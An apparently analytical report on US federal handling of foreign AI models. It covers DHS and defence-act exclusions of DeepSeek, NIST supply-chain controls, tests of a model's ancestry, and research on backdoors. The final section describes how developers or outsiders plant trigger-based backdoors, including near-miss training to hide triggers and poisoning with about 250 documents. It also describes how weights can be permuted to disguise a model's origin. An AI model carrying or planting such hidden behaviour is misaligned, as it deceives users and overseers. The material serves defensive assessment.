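Critics think the D.C. Circuit still went too far. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words indicate narrower threats. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about which activities could make them a risk. Frazier's reading seems more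 natural than the court's, because the definition lists "manipulate" after sabotage and malicious functions, and a general word at the end of such a list usually takes its meaning from the words before it.

The wider reading would also make it easier to exclude foreign models. An agency head would need only a reasonable basis to fear that Alibaba might manipulate Qwen, even without finding a backdoor. Openly known features could count too. DeepSeek censors some political subjects by design, which stops the model from doing what a user asks. This is close to what the majority feared from Anthropic.

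The Pentagon's remaining fear about Claude concerned future versions. That reasoning does not apply to downloaded weights that an agency never updates, so the agency would have to base an exclusion on what the developer might have done before release. Section 1532 names DeepSeek, so the Pentagon must remove the company's models even without a finding about them.

If DeepSeek challenges Homeland Security's order, its case will go to the D.C. Circuit under the same 2018 act and definition of supply-chain risk. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns the September ruling, DeepSeek will have to persuade the judges that the government's fear of manipulation was unreasonable, and the lack of a proven backdoor may not be enough.

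## What do controls SR-3 and SR-5 require when a model is downloaded?

Homeland Security's order covers DeepSeek but not China's other AI developers, such as Alibaba. A civilian agency that wants to run a model from one of these other developers has to judge the risk itself, unless its own policy already forbids the model. The authorizing official makes that judgement using security controls, which are the safeguards and procedures an agency puts in place for a system. SR-3 and SR-5 deal most directly with how a component is chosen, obtained and protected on its way into the system. Neither mentions a country, and SR-5 is written for purchases, so the agency has to adapt it when an engineer downloads a model for free.

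### Where the two controls sit

Federal agencies select their controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53. Many controls have enhancements, which add a more specific requirement and are numbered in brackets, as in SR-5(2). The SR family covers supply-chain risk management and has 12 controls. SR-5 took over an item from an older control in the acquisition family, according to csf.tools' *SR-5*. This helps explain why SR-5 reads like a purchasing rule.

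Agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much harm a security failure would do. They start from the matching baseline, a minimum set of controls from the catalogue, which they can then adjust. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* includes SR-3 and SR-5 in all three baselines but omits all their enhancements, as well as SR-4, the control on provenance. SR-6, on reviewing suppliers, appears only in the moderate and high baselines.

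The baselines therefore require an ordinary office system to have some supply-chain protections, but not a provenance record under SR-4 or the pre-selection assessment in SR-5(2). Those two would be among the most useful for a model on a hub. An agency can add them. CISA's guidance for high-value assets, the civilian systems that most need protection, includes SR-5(2) and two of the SR-4 enhancements, according to *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). That guide, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, adapts NIST's controls to AI.

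FedRAMP assesses cloud services for federal use. Its *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* lists SR-3 and SR-5 in the baselines for service classes B, C and D. In extra guidance on SR-3, FedRAMP tells providers to document the custody of devices, including replacements, before they enter the system. It gives no extra guidance on SR-5, and neither control's entry mentions AI models.

### What SR-3 requires

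SR-3 has three parts. The agency must:

- set up a process, with the staff it names, to find and fix weaknesses in the supply chain of a system or component
- use protections of its choice against supply-chain risks, and to limit the harm if something goes wrong
- document those processes and protections in its security and privacy plans, its supply-chain risk management plan or another document it names

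The controls fit a downloaded model reasonably well because NIST defines the supply chain broadly. The definition includes the organisations and tools used in research, design, acquisition, delivery and maintenance, whether or not anyone paid for them. For a model, that would cover the developer, whoever fine-tuned or compressed it, the hub that hosted it, and the program that downloaded the file.

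The weakness is that each agency writes the most important part itself. NIST leaves a blank in the second requirement for "organization-defined supply chain controls", which one agency might fill with a malware scan and another with a month of testing.

### What SR-5 requires

Under SR-5, the agency must use acquisition strategies, contract tools and procurement methods to protect against, identify and reduce supply-chain risks. The control is a single sentence with one blank, where the agency specifies which strategies, tools and methods it will use.

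NIST suggests methods such as hiding what a product is for, buying through an intermediary, requiring tamper-evident packaging, and using trusted distributors. Agencies can also reward suppliers for openness about their security practices, write contract terms against tainted components, and restrict purchases from untrustworthy suppliers. NIST says these methods may protect against malicious software, backdoors, and poor development practices.

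Some of these ideas also apply to model weights downloaded for free. An agency that downloads the same public file as everyone else, without revealing who it is, makes it harder for an attacker to prepare a special copy for the government. Trusted distribution could mean an internal store of approved models. But without a contract, an agency cannot require a warranty, and a developer that earns nothing from the agency has little reason to respond to its incentives.

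The enhancements are optional unless an agency or another rule adds them. The last column gives one way to apply each to a downloaded model.

| Enhancement | What it requires | Possible use for a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| SR-3(1), diverse supply base | Use a range of sources for chosen components | Keep another developer's model ready |
| SR-3(2), limitation of harm | Limit the harm from attackers who identify and target the agency's supply chain | Avoid custom versions made for the agency |
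| SR-3(3), sub-tier flow-down | Repeat the main contractor's controls in subcontracts | None for the download itself, but useful if a contractor installs the model |
| SR-5(1), adequate supply | Ensure enough of the critical components | Save the weights in case the hub deletes them |
| SR-5(2), prior assessment | Assess a component before selecting, accepting, modifying or updating it | Inspect and test the files at each of those points |

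SR-5(2) is the most useful of the five for open weights because it doesn't depend on a purchase. Under it, the agency would assess a model each time it selects, accepts, modifies or updates one. An engineer selects a model by choosing it on a hub and accepts it by copying it onto an agency machine. Fine-tuning or quantizing the model modifies it, and switching to the developer's next release is an update.

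NIST says these assessments should look for evidence of tampering and for accidental or deliberate vulnerabilities, including malicious code and backdoors. The methods it lists include X-ray inspection and penetration testing, in which testers attack the system as an intruder would. Most of these methods suit hardware and ordinary software, and NIST does not explain how to find a backdoor in a model's weights.

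### How country of origin enters the decision

Origin appears in NIST's explanation of SR-6, which lists foreign ownership, control or influence as part of a supplier review, along with the supplier's security practices and its ability to assess its own suppliers. The baseline for low-impact systems omits SR-6, so no one has to carry out that review for them.

SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk, helps agencies decide how much weight to give such factors. It divides the work among agency leaders (who set the strategy), the people responsible for a mission, and the owners of individual systems. The current edition also has its own baseline of supply-chain controls, which Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-161 R1* (2026) compares with the framework's list.

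An agency's leaders could decide that the risk of using any Chinese model is unacceptable and ban them all, allow them only on disconnected machines, or treat them like any other model. Under an exclusion order, they no longer have this choice. An office must remove a DeepSeek model, however good its tests of the model are, or persuade CISA to grant an exception.

### Why free downloads fit badly

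The lack of a contract with the developer also causes problems under other controls. SR-8, which is in all three baselines, requires agencies to make agreements with organisations in the supply chain so that they hear about compromises. SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues, gives assessors questions with model answers, and its answer for SR-8 is that the agency has agreements with the developers or vendors to ensure prompt notice. An office that has simply downloaded Qwen can't truthfully give that answer. If Alibaba later found a flaw, it would have no contractual duty to tell the office and wouldn't know that the office had a copy.

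Reviewing the supplier is also harder. Alibaba is a large company with a public record, but the person who compressed one of its models and uploaded the result may be known only by a username. Neither has to answer questions from the office doing the review.

A free download can also bypass the contracting officer, who might otherwise have asked where the model came from. MITRE addresses this under SR-3 by asking how the agency keeps out unvetted public and open-source models and how it tracks a model's chain of custody. Its SR-5 questions cover the computing environment and the AI software, but none is specifically about the model.

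An agency could restore some of the missing protections by paying an American company to supply and support the same weights. The contract could require the company to report flaws, keep records and replace a faulty copy. But the company might know no more than the agency about how Alibaba trained the model, so the contract would improve accountability more than knowledge of the weights.

### What NIST's AI overlays add

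NIST is writing control overlays for AI, which adapt the general catalogue to a particular technology. An overlay can add or remove controls, suggest how to fill in a control's blanks, and explain how a control applies. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that agencies can manage AI risks with methods similar to those for any other software. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays.

SR-3 had a small role in the early material. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) listed it among possible controls against model poisoning, described there as deliberate corruption that can include hidden backdoors. The list did not include SR-5, but it was only a partial example.

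The latest draft, an outline that NIST (2026) released in January, covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. It proposes SR-4 and SR-11, which deals with counterfeit components, but lists neither SR-3 nor SR-5. Both are still required, because the draft assumes that an agency has already put the moderate baseline in place, and that baseline includes them. The draft gives AI-specific advice on some other controls in the baseline, but agencies still lack such advice on these two. NIST says the list is incomplete. Adding SR-4 would be an improvement, since no baseline now requires it.

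The draft is less helpful on downloaded third-party models. Its examples contrast a model on the agency's premises with a third-party model in the cloud. Qwen weights on an agency server would count as on-premises, even though a third party trained them. For developer testing, the draft assumes that the methods for analysing threats are consistent whether the agency or an outside vendor trained the model. An agency can require this in a vendor's contract, but it can't enforce it on the developer of a free model.

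NIST planned to publish full drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, followed by a volume on generative AI. On 20 October, the January outline was still the newest draft on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The planned use cases are otherwise the same. One of them, an on-premises language model that writes summaries for an organisation's staff, is close to the example below, but agencies don't yet have NIST's advice on it.

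### A worked example: summarising inspection reports

Suppose an inspection office in a civilian agency wants to use a Qwen model to summarise long reports about manufacturers. The system has a moderate impact rating and runs on a network with no outside connection. The office found no exclusion orders against Alibaba on SAM.gov, and its agency has no ban of its own.

The office first has to identify the exact model. DeepSeek has published distilled versions of R1 built on Qwen models, so a file with "Qwen" in its name could fall under the order against DeepSeek. The office chooses Alibaba's original release and calculates its hash, a short code derived from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.

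The entries in the office's security plan could read as follows. NIST does not prescribe this wording, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| Control | Possible entry | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|---|
| SR-3, finding weaknesses | "The system owner, security officer and a supply-chain specialist review the weights, the accompanying files and the software that runs them before first use and before any change. They record who trained the model, who uploaded it and who has handled our copy." | The signed review, and a download record showing the date, account and version |
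| SR-3, protections | "We scan the files on a separate machine before moving them to the disconnected network. The model can read a report and write a summary, but cannot run code or open other files. An inspector checks a summary against the report before relying on it for a decision." | Scan results, the recorded hash and a fresh one from the installed file, the model's permissions, and a sample of checked summaries |
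| SR-3, documentation | "The system security plan contains these procedures, and the system owner updates it after every change." | The plan and its change history |
| SR-5 | "We have no contract with the developer. Staff may install models only from the agency's internal store. We compared this model with two from other countries and recorded our reasons for choosing it. The contractor that maintains the server must report any flaw it learns of within three days." | The comparison, the contractor's terms, and a list of who can add models to the store |
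| SR-5(2), added by choice | "Before we select, install, modify or update the model, we test it on 200 reports that inspectors have already summarised." | The test reports, the results, and an explanation of any serious errors |

Because the system is rated moderate, the office must also review the supplier under SR-6. It could note in that review that Alibaba is subject to China's intelligence law. On a disconnected network, the law is relevant only to tampering before release, so the office would have to judge how likely such tampering is and how much damage a misleading summary could do.

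An assessor could confirm most of the entries by inspecting the system. Matching hashes would show that the installed file is the one the office downloaded. If Alibaba had published a hash through a separate channel, a match with it would also be good evidence that the office had Alibaba's release, though neither match would show that the release was safe.

The test of 200 reports has a similar limit. It should reveal a model that often leaves out important findings, but it could miss a backdoor that affects only reports mentioning a particular manufacturer. If one report in 10,000 named that manufacturer, a random sample of 200 would have about a 2 per cent chance of including such a report. An office that processed 10,000 reports a year would receive an average of one a year, probably without having tested the model on any.

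Having inspectors check the summaries is a better protection because it doesn't depend on knowing the trigger, and it also catches ordinary mistakes. However, an inspector who reads every report in full to check its summary saves little time. The office could require full checks only when a summary will affect a decision, but then an omission might make a serious report look unimportant, and nobody would check it.

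If the office later fine-tuned the model on its own reports, it would need to repeat the review and the test. Kressel and colleagues add that the agency should then treat the weights as sensitive, because someone might extract information from the reports by querying the model. A model that only reads the reports does not store them in its weights.

Even with every entry in place, the office would not know what data Alibaba trained the model on, whether anyone had tampered with that data, or whether the weights contained a trigger that its tests had missed. It also might not hear about flaws discovered later. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning may escape even careful monitoring and testing. They are particularly concerned about the unknown training data of Chinese models, but also say that commercial developers in general describe their training data poorly. An American open-weight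 model could leave the office with many of the same unknowns.

The authorizing official could reasonably approve the system if inspectors check the important summaries and the model can do nothing else. An official at another agency could examine the same file and evidence, give more weight to Alibaba's exposure to Chinese law, and refuse. Both agencies could comply with SR-3 and SR-5.

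## When does a product built on a foreign model count as foreign?

The inspection office knew it had Alibaba's original Qwen release because it had chosen the file. A buyer of a finished product usually has only the vendor's description, and the vendor may have retrained and renamed the model inside the product. In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China warn that each such derivative carries the original's training and behaviour without any disclosure of its origin.

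Federal texts treat these products in different ways. Homeland Security's order covers products that vendors developed with DeepSeek's work, while section 1532 of the 2026 defence act defines covered AI by who developed it. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed limiting contractors to American AI.

### "Implementations" and "successors"

The order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but published accounts of it don't define "implementations". The Korea Times paraphrases the wording as third-party products "using" DeepSeek implementations, which suggests that the product must contain or call a DeepSeek model. A product "developed using" an implementation might contain nothing from DeepSeek, for example if a programmer had only asked DeepSeek's chatbot to correct some code.

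Programmers also use "implementation" for code that carries out a method. DeepSeek has published such code, including routines that make large models run faster. Some of these routines can be used by vLLM, an open-source program that many organisations use to run models from any developer. Read literally, the order could require an agency to remove vLLM from a server that runs only American models. DHS probably did not intend this, since none of its stated reasons concerns such code. It is more sensible to read the order as covering products that run a DeepSeek model, including an altered one.

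Section 1532 covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", according to the text in AGORA. The natural reading is that "developed by" applies to both nouns, so a successor is a later model from DeepSeek itself. But "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek already includes its later models, so this reading makes "successor" redundant. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make words in a statute redundant. A lawyer could therefore argue that "successor" must extend to models that other people derive from DeepSeek's.

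The Pentagon has a simpler argument for covering a lightly altered model. If an American company changes R1's answers on a few subjects, DeepSeek still developed most of the resulting model. This argument weakens as the American company does more of the training, and the section sets no threshold for when it stops applying.

### GSA's "American AI" test

GSA's March draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to use "only American AI Systems", defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It would also have prohibited foreign AI systems, including any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". This would have excluded French and Canadian models as well as Chinese ones.

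Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains that the draft covered both the AI contractors supplied to the government and the AI they used in their own work. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, objected to the definition and suggested excluding incidental uses, such as AI embedded in ordinary commercial tools.

GSA replaced the ban in a new draft on 17 June. The draft would have required contractors to "maximize" their use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. It allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, if they introduced no security or foreign-control risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

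Law firms interpret the two drafts differently. Crowell & Moring says the March version did not define "American AI Systems", although the definition appears at the start of that draft. The firm describes the June test as a flexible preference. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) agrees that the American-only rule was dropped, but presents the provisions on foreign control as requirements: no foreign government may control the model or compel disclosure of government data, and no adversary government may develop, manage or operate the model. A private Chinese developer's model could pass or fail depending on how much control a contracting officer thinks the Chinese government has over it.

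The June clause would also have reached developers with no government contract. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the clause's requirements had to pass down the whole supply chain. A vendor can't impose terms on a company whose weights it simply downloaded. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that don't host services. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

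GSA issued the clause as a class deviation effective 19 October 2026 and planned to add it to its main shared contracts on 6 November. A formal rulemaking will follow, though GSA has set no dates. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause now applies only to AI the government is buying, not to tools that contractors use internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

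The final version still has requirements on origin and foreign control, but contractors don't have to pass them down to subcontractors for a "fully open model", whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public. The same exception applies to openly licensed software components. The exception doesn't apply to an "open-weight model", whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and most downloadable American models are open-weight models.

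### Six products under the three wordings

The March draft appears in this table because it contains the plainest version of the "American AI" test, although GSA has abandoned it.

| Product | DHS order | Section 1532 | GSA's March draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 on an American company's cloud | Covered | Covered | Barred |
| R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained R1 | Covered on most readings | Arguable | Barred |
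| A Llama model that an American company trained on R1's outputs | Arguable | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| An American coding tool built on Moonshot's Kimi | Not covered | Not covered unless the Secretary issues guidance | Barred |
| An AI product that contains DeepSeek's published code | Covered on a literal reading | Probably not covered | Barred on a literal reading |
| An AI product that uses only DeepSeek's published training method | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably allowed |

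In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its political censorship. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, collected about 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained R1 further on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the model's mathematics and reasoning scores barely changed. Because Perplexity deliberately preserved most of R1's abilities, the case for treating R1 1776 as DeepSeek's AI is fairly strong. This example does not show whether such retraining would also remove a backdoor.

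The Llama case depends on who did the training. DeepSeek fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It published the resulting models under its own name, so section 1532 covers them even though their starting weights came from Meta. If an American company did the same work with R1's answers, that company would be the developer, and the product would contain none of DeepSeek's weights. The DHS order might still apply, because the company would have used a DeepSeek model to develop the product. Under GSA's draft, the answer would depend on whether training examples count as "components".

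A product that uses only a published foreign method is further removed from the foreign developer. DeepSeek introduced a training technique called group relative policy optimization, in which a model answers the same question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Developers in many countries now use it. An American company that writes its own code for the technique receives no weights, data or software from DeepSeek, so using the technique gives DeepSeek no way to plant anything in the product. If the company copied DeepSeek's code instead, its engineers could at least inspect it.

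### Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026 Anysphere, a San Francisco company, launched a model for Cursor called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on another company's model. Within a day or so, a user found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5" in Cursor's traffic. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. Anysphere then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake.

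Moonshot did not object to the use of its model. It said Cursor had access through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial arrangement. Under Moonshot's licence, very large commercial users must display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently in their products. This condition is unrelated to national security, but a federal buyer would have learned more from that display than from Anysphere's announcement.

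Whether Composer 2 seems mostly foreign or mostly American depends on the measure. An Anysphere executive said that about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into Moonshot's base model and the rest into Anysphere's own training. By that measure, Composer 2 is mostly American. But Anysphere started from Moonshot's weights, and much of what the model knows about language and programming probably comes from Moonshot's training. A rule that counted a model as American once half the computing was American would approve Composer 2 without anyone examining Moonshot's work.

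The DHS order and section 1532's mandatory ban do not apply, because Moonshot is not DeepSeek. The Secretary of Defense could issue guidance against Moonshot's AI, as he could against Alibaba's. He would need to specify whether the guidance covered Composer 2, because Anysphere could argue that it had developed the model itself.

GSA's final clause could apply if an agency bought Cursor for its own programmers. It would not normally cover a contractor whose engineers used Cursor internally to write software for the same agency. The government's data might be equally safe in both cases, but in the second the agency would still receive and run code that the model wrote. Nvidia told GSA that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That principle is good for protecting prompts but does little about flawed code.

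A vendor can also change the base model later. GSA asked whether the June draft dealt adequately with model changes that could covertly affect outputs "without changing the contracting entity". According to Will, the final clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. A switch from an American base model to a better Chinese one might have none of these effects, so an agency that cares about the base model should require the vendor to name it in the contract and report any replacement.

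### How to test a model's ancestry

If a vendor will not name its base model, or an agency doubts the answer, technical tests can help identify it. The most reliable tests compare weights. Developers usually set a model's weights to random numbers before training, and two models that start from different numbers end up with unrelated weights even if their training data is similar. Fine-tuning normally changes the existing weights only slightly, so a derived model's weights stay recognisably close to those of its base model.

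Someone who wants to hide the relationship can rearrange a model's weights without changing what the model does, for example by reordering its artificial neurons, the small units that make up each layer. Comparing the two files directly would then miss the relationship, so better tests first match the corresponding neurons. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A second test, designed to withstand such disguises, could also show which layers of one model came from another.

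Zeng, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) reported a perfect score for their own method in *AWM*, on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The related pairs included models that developers had pruned or trained much further. These results are excellent, but the tester needs the weights of both models. Anysphere does not publish Composer 2's weights, so a customer could not have run either test on it.

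The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it, provides a quicker clue. Developers often build their own, with a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or more pieces. A customer without the weights can sometimes send unusual text through an API and compare the token counts with those of a known model. Matching counts on many samples suggest a shared tokenizer but do not prove shared weights, because a developer can train a new model with another company's published tokenizer. Different counts do not rule out a derived model either, because a vendor can replace the tokenizer and do some retraining.

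Testers can also compare what two models write. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to a suspected parent and child and checked whether they chose the same next token more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derived. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, while R1 has 671 billion, so these figures may not hold for the models agencies worry about most.

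The results would also look worse if few of the products tested were derived from a foreign model. Suppose 20 of an agency's 1,000 AI products contain a DeepSeek model, and a test finds 85 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 17 products correctly and about 10 wrongly, and miss three. The agency could use those results to decide which vendors to question, but it would need further evidence to justify removing a product.

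Extensive retraining can make a model's outputs diverge from those of the model it was built on. A vendor can also unintentionally defeat a comparison of outputs by adding hidden instructions to every prompt or sending different requests to different models. Distillation is even harder to trace, because the student model may start from different weights. But the student may pick up its teacher's style, and chatbots' styles are distinctive enough that a classifier trained by Sun, Yin, Xu and colleagues in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1 per cent of the time.

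But a resemblance in style does not show how the student model got it. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that its output sometimes identified it as ChatGPT. Training on answers collected from OpenAI's service could explain this, but so could training on the many ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the web.

### American outputs in Chinese models

The US government says that Chinese developers also copy American models on a large scale. According to Bot Mutiny, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said in their advisory of 8 September 2026 (AA26-251A) that malicious distillation by DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers involved "millions of exchanges/requests". The two House committees say that federal investigations found the developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committees also conclude that American firms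 help supply training data for Chinese models.

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. It attributed more than 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies and based the attributions partly on its own account records, which outsiders cannot check.

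The agencies say the six developers extracted billions of tokens, but a large model trains on trillions. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of output from American models would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total, even if DeepSeek had collected them all itself. That output could still have much more influence than its share suggests, because developers use such material late in training to teach particular skills. DeepSeek's Llama models gained a lot from fewer than a million well-chosen examples.

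The accusation complicates any definition of origin based on training data. If training on R1's answers makes a Llama model Chinese, training on Claude's answers should make a Chinese model partly American. Yet no agency would consider DeepSeek's models safer for that reason, since DeepSeek chose which answers to use and did the training. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to train Kimi K2.5, some of what Anysphere's Composer 2 inherited from that Chinese model originally came from an American one.

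### Data, training and control

An agency could avoid much of this difficulty by asking about data, training and control separately. Control over the prompts and over later changes to the model depends on who runs it, wherever the weights came from.

To assess the risk of hidden behaviour, the agency needs to know who trained the model at each stage. DeepSeek and then Perplexity trained R1 1776, and Moonshot and then Anysphere trained Composer 2. The origin of the training data matters too, mainly because someone could have poisoned it. An American company that trained a Llama model on a million of R1's answers could at least search those answers for suspicious examples, but a company that starts from DeepSeek's weights has no list of the data used to train them.

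A vendor could supply most of this in a short record listing the base model and its exact version, every company that trained it further, any model whose outputs it was trained on, and the operator of the servers. If the developer of an open-weight base model refuses to describe its training data, the vendor should note that in the record. An official could then apply the DHS order or section 1532 without guessing a product's origin from its name, and could treat a model trained on DeepSeek's answers differently from one that sends prompts to DeepSeek.

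## How can a backdoor get into a model's weights during training?

A record of who trained a model matters because anyone who influences the training can change what the model does, sometimes without anyone noticing. A developer can plant a backdoor on its own initiative or under government orders. An outsider can also plant one in a model from any country by putting poisoned text where the developer will collect it.

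### Two behaviours in one model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, define a backdoored model with a simple formula. Let x be the prompt, y the model's output and T the trigger. The probability of each output is then:

- p_b(y | x) if x does not contain T, where b stands for the baseline behaviour
- p_t(y | x) if x contains T, where t stands for the attacker's target behaviour

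The formula also fits a model that openly refuses to discuss certain political subjects. A backdoor is different because the user doesn't know about the condition.

Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and its false trigger rate, which is the share of prompts without the trigger that also produce it. An attacker wants the first close to 100 per cent and the second close to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned 39 models to repeat an insult whenever the prompt contained a certain string. All 39 repeated the insult on at least 96 per cent of prompts with the string and on no more than 7 per cent of prompts without it.

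A trigger can be an odd string of characters, but it can also be a subject, a person's name or, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, and other work in which it was the act of fine-tuning the model. If an agency tested a model with a fine-tuning trigger and then fine-tuned it on its own documents, the agency would activate the backdoor after testing.

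Ordinary benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, so they miss a backdoor unless a question happens to contain the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on poisoned and on clean text and compared their scores. On a set of general benchmarks, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent. A longer benchmark would not have exposed the backdoor unless its designers had guessed what kind of trigger to include. An agency can easily put its own name and the names of its systems into test prompts, but that tests for only one family of triggers.

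### What a developer can plant

A developer chooses all the training data, runs every stage of training and decides which version to release. It can plant a backdoor late in the process, during fine-tuning, when a small amount of data has a large effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues needed only about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, for their insult backdoor. The developer can also measure both rates before release and retrain the model if the results are unsatisfactory.

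This control lets an attacker target a backdoor very precisely. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built several backdoored models to test their detector. They trained one, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to favour economic redistribution only when the writer both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. The training data included near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but are paired with normal answers. These train the model to answer normally unless the full trigger is present, so the backdoor is less likely to be exposed by accident.

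A backdoor that produces subtle behaviour is harder to confine to its trigger than one that produces a repeated insult. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt a well-known backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt mentions one year and safe code when it mentions another. Their first models also wrote insecure code in 40 to 70 per cent of tests that mentioned no year, which an ordinary security review of the code would have caught. After they simplified the design, five of the six models wrote insecure code on about 10 to 15 per cent of prompts without the trigger, and the sixth did so on 86 per cent.

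A model's size is not much of an obstacle to planting a backdoor. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three full-size copies of DeepSeek-V3 and challenged the public to find them. The contestant zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 hours of chip time on this. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that is about $60,000, which any large AI company could afford.

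A developer acting on a government's orders, or a rogue employee, could therefore plant a backdoor with few resources and routine techniques. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and an attacker might infiltrate one, though researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning web text.

### What an outsider can plant

An outsider can only publish text and hope that a developer collects it. In the scenario Hu and colleagues studied, the attacker doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the training data or the later stages of training, and can't test the result.

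| | Developer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| What they control | All the data and every stage of training | Some public text, which the developer may discard |
| Can they test the backdoor before release? | Yes | No |
| Can they choose the trigger? | Yes, including combinations of conditions | Yes, but they can't confirm that the model learned it |
| Whose models can they affect? | Their own, and models derived from them | Those of any developer that collects the text |

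An outsider can still target a particular victim by choosing the right trigger. One trigger Hu and colleagues used was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the company's own computers would supply without further effort by the attacker. The backdoor also worked on paths absent from the poisoned text, and it almost never activated on prompts without the trigger.

Other backdoors are less exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of the trigger often worked, and in one very small model a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words could also set off a backdoor. Testers may therefore not have to guess the exact trigger. A developer can make a backdoor more exact by training on near misses, but an outsider cannot check whether near misses are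 needed.

### The 250-document result

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that is more text than an attacker could realistically control, so poisoning seemed to become harder as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

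The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to write gibberish after a certain string. They ran every combination three times and repeated the runs for the two smaller sizes with half and with double the text, for a total of 72 models.

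The team detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly degraded. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens, roughly a sixth of the share that Vassilev's NIST slides gave as sufficient.

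The same pattern appeared when the team taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. In the Llama experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

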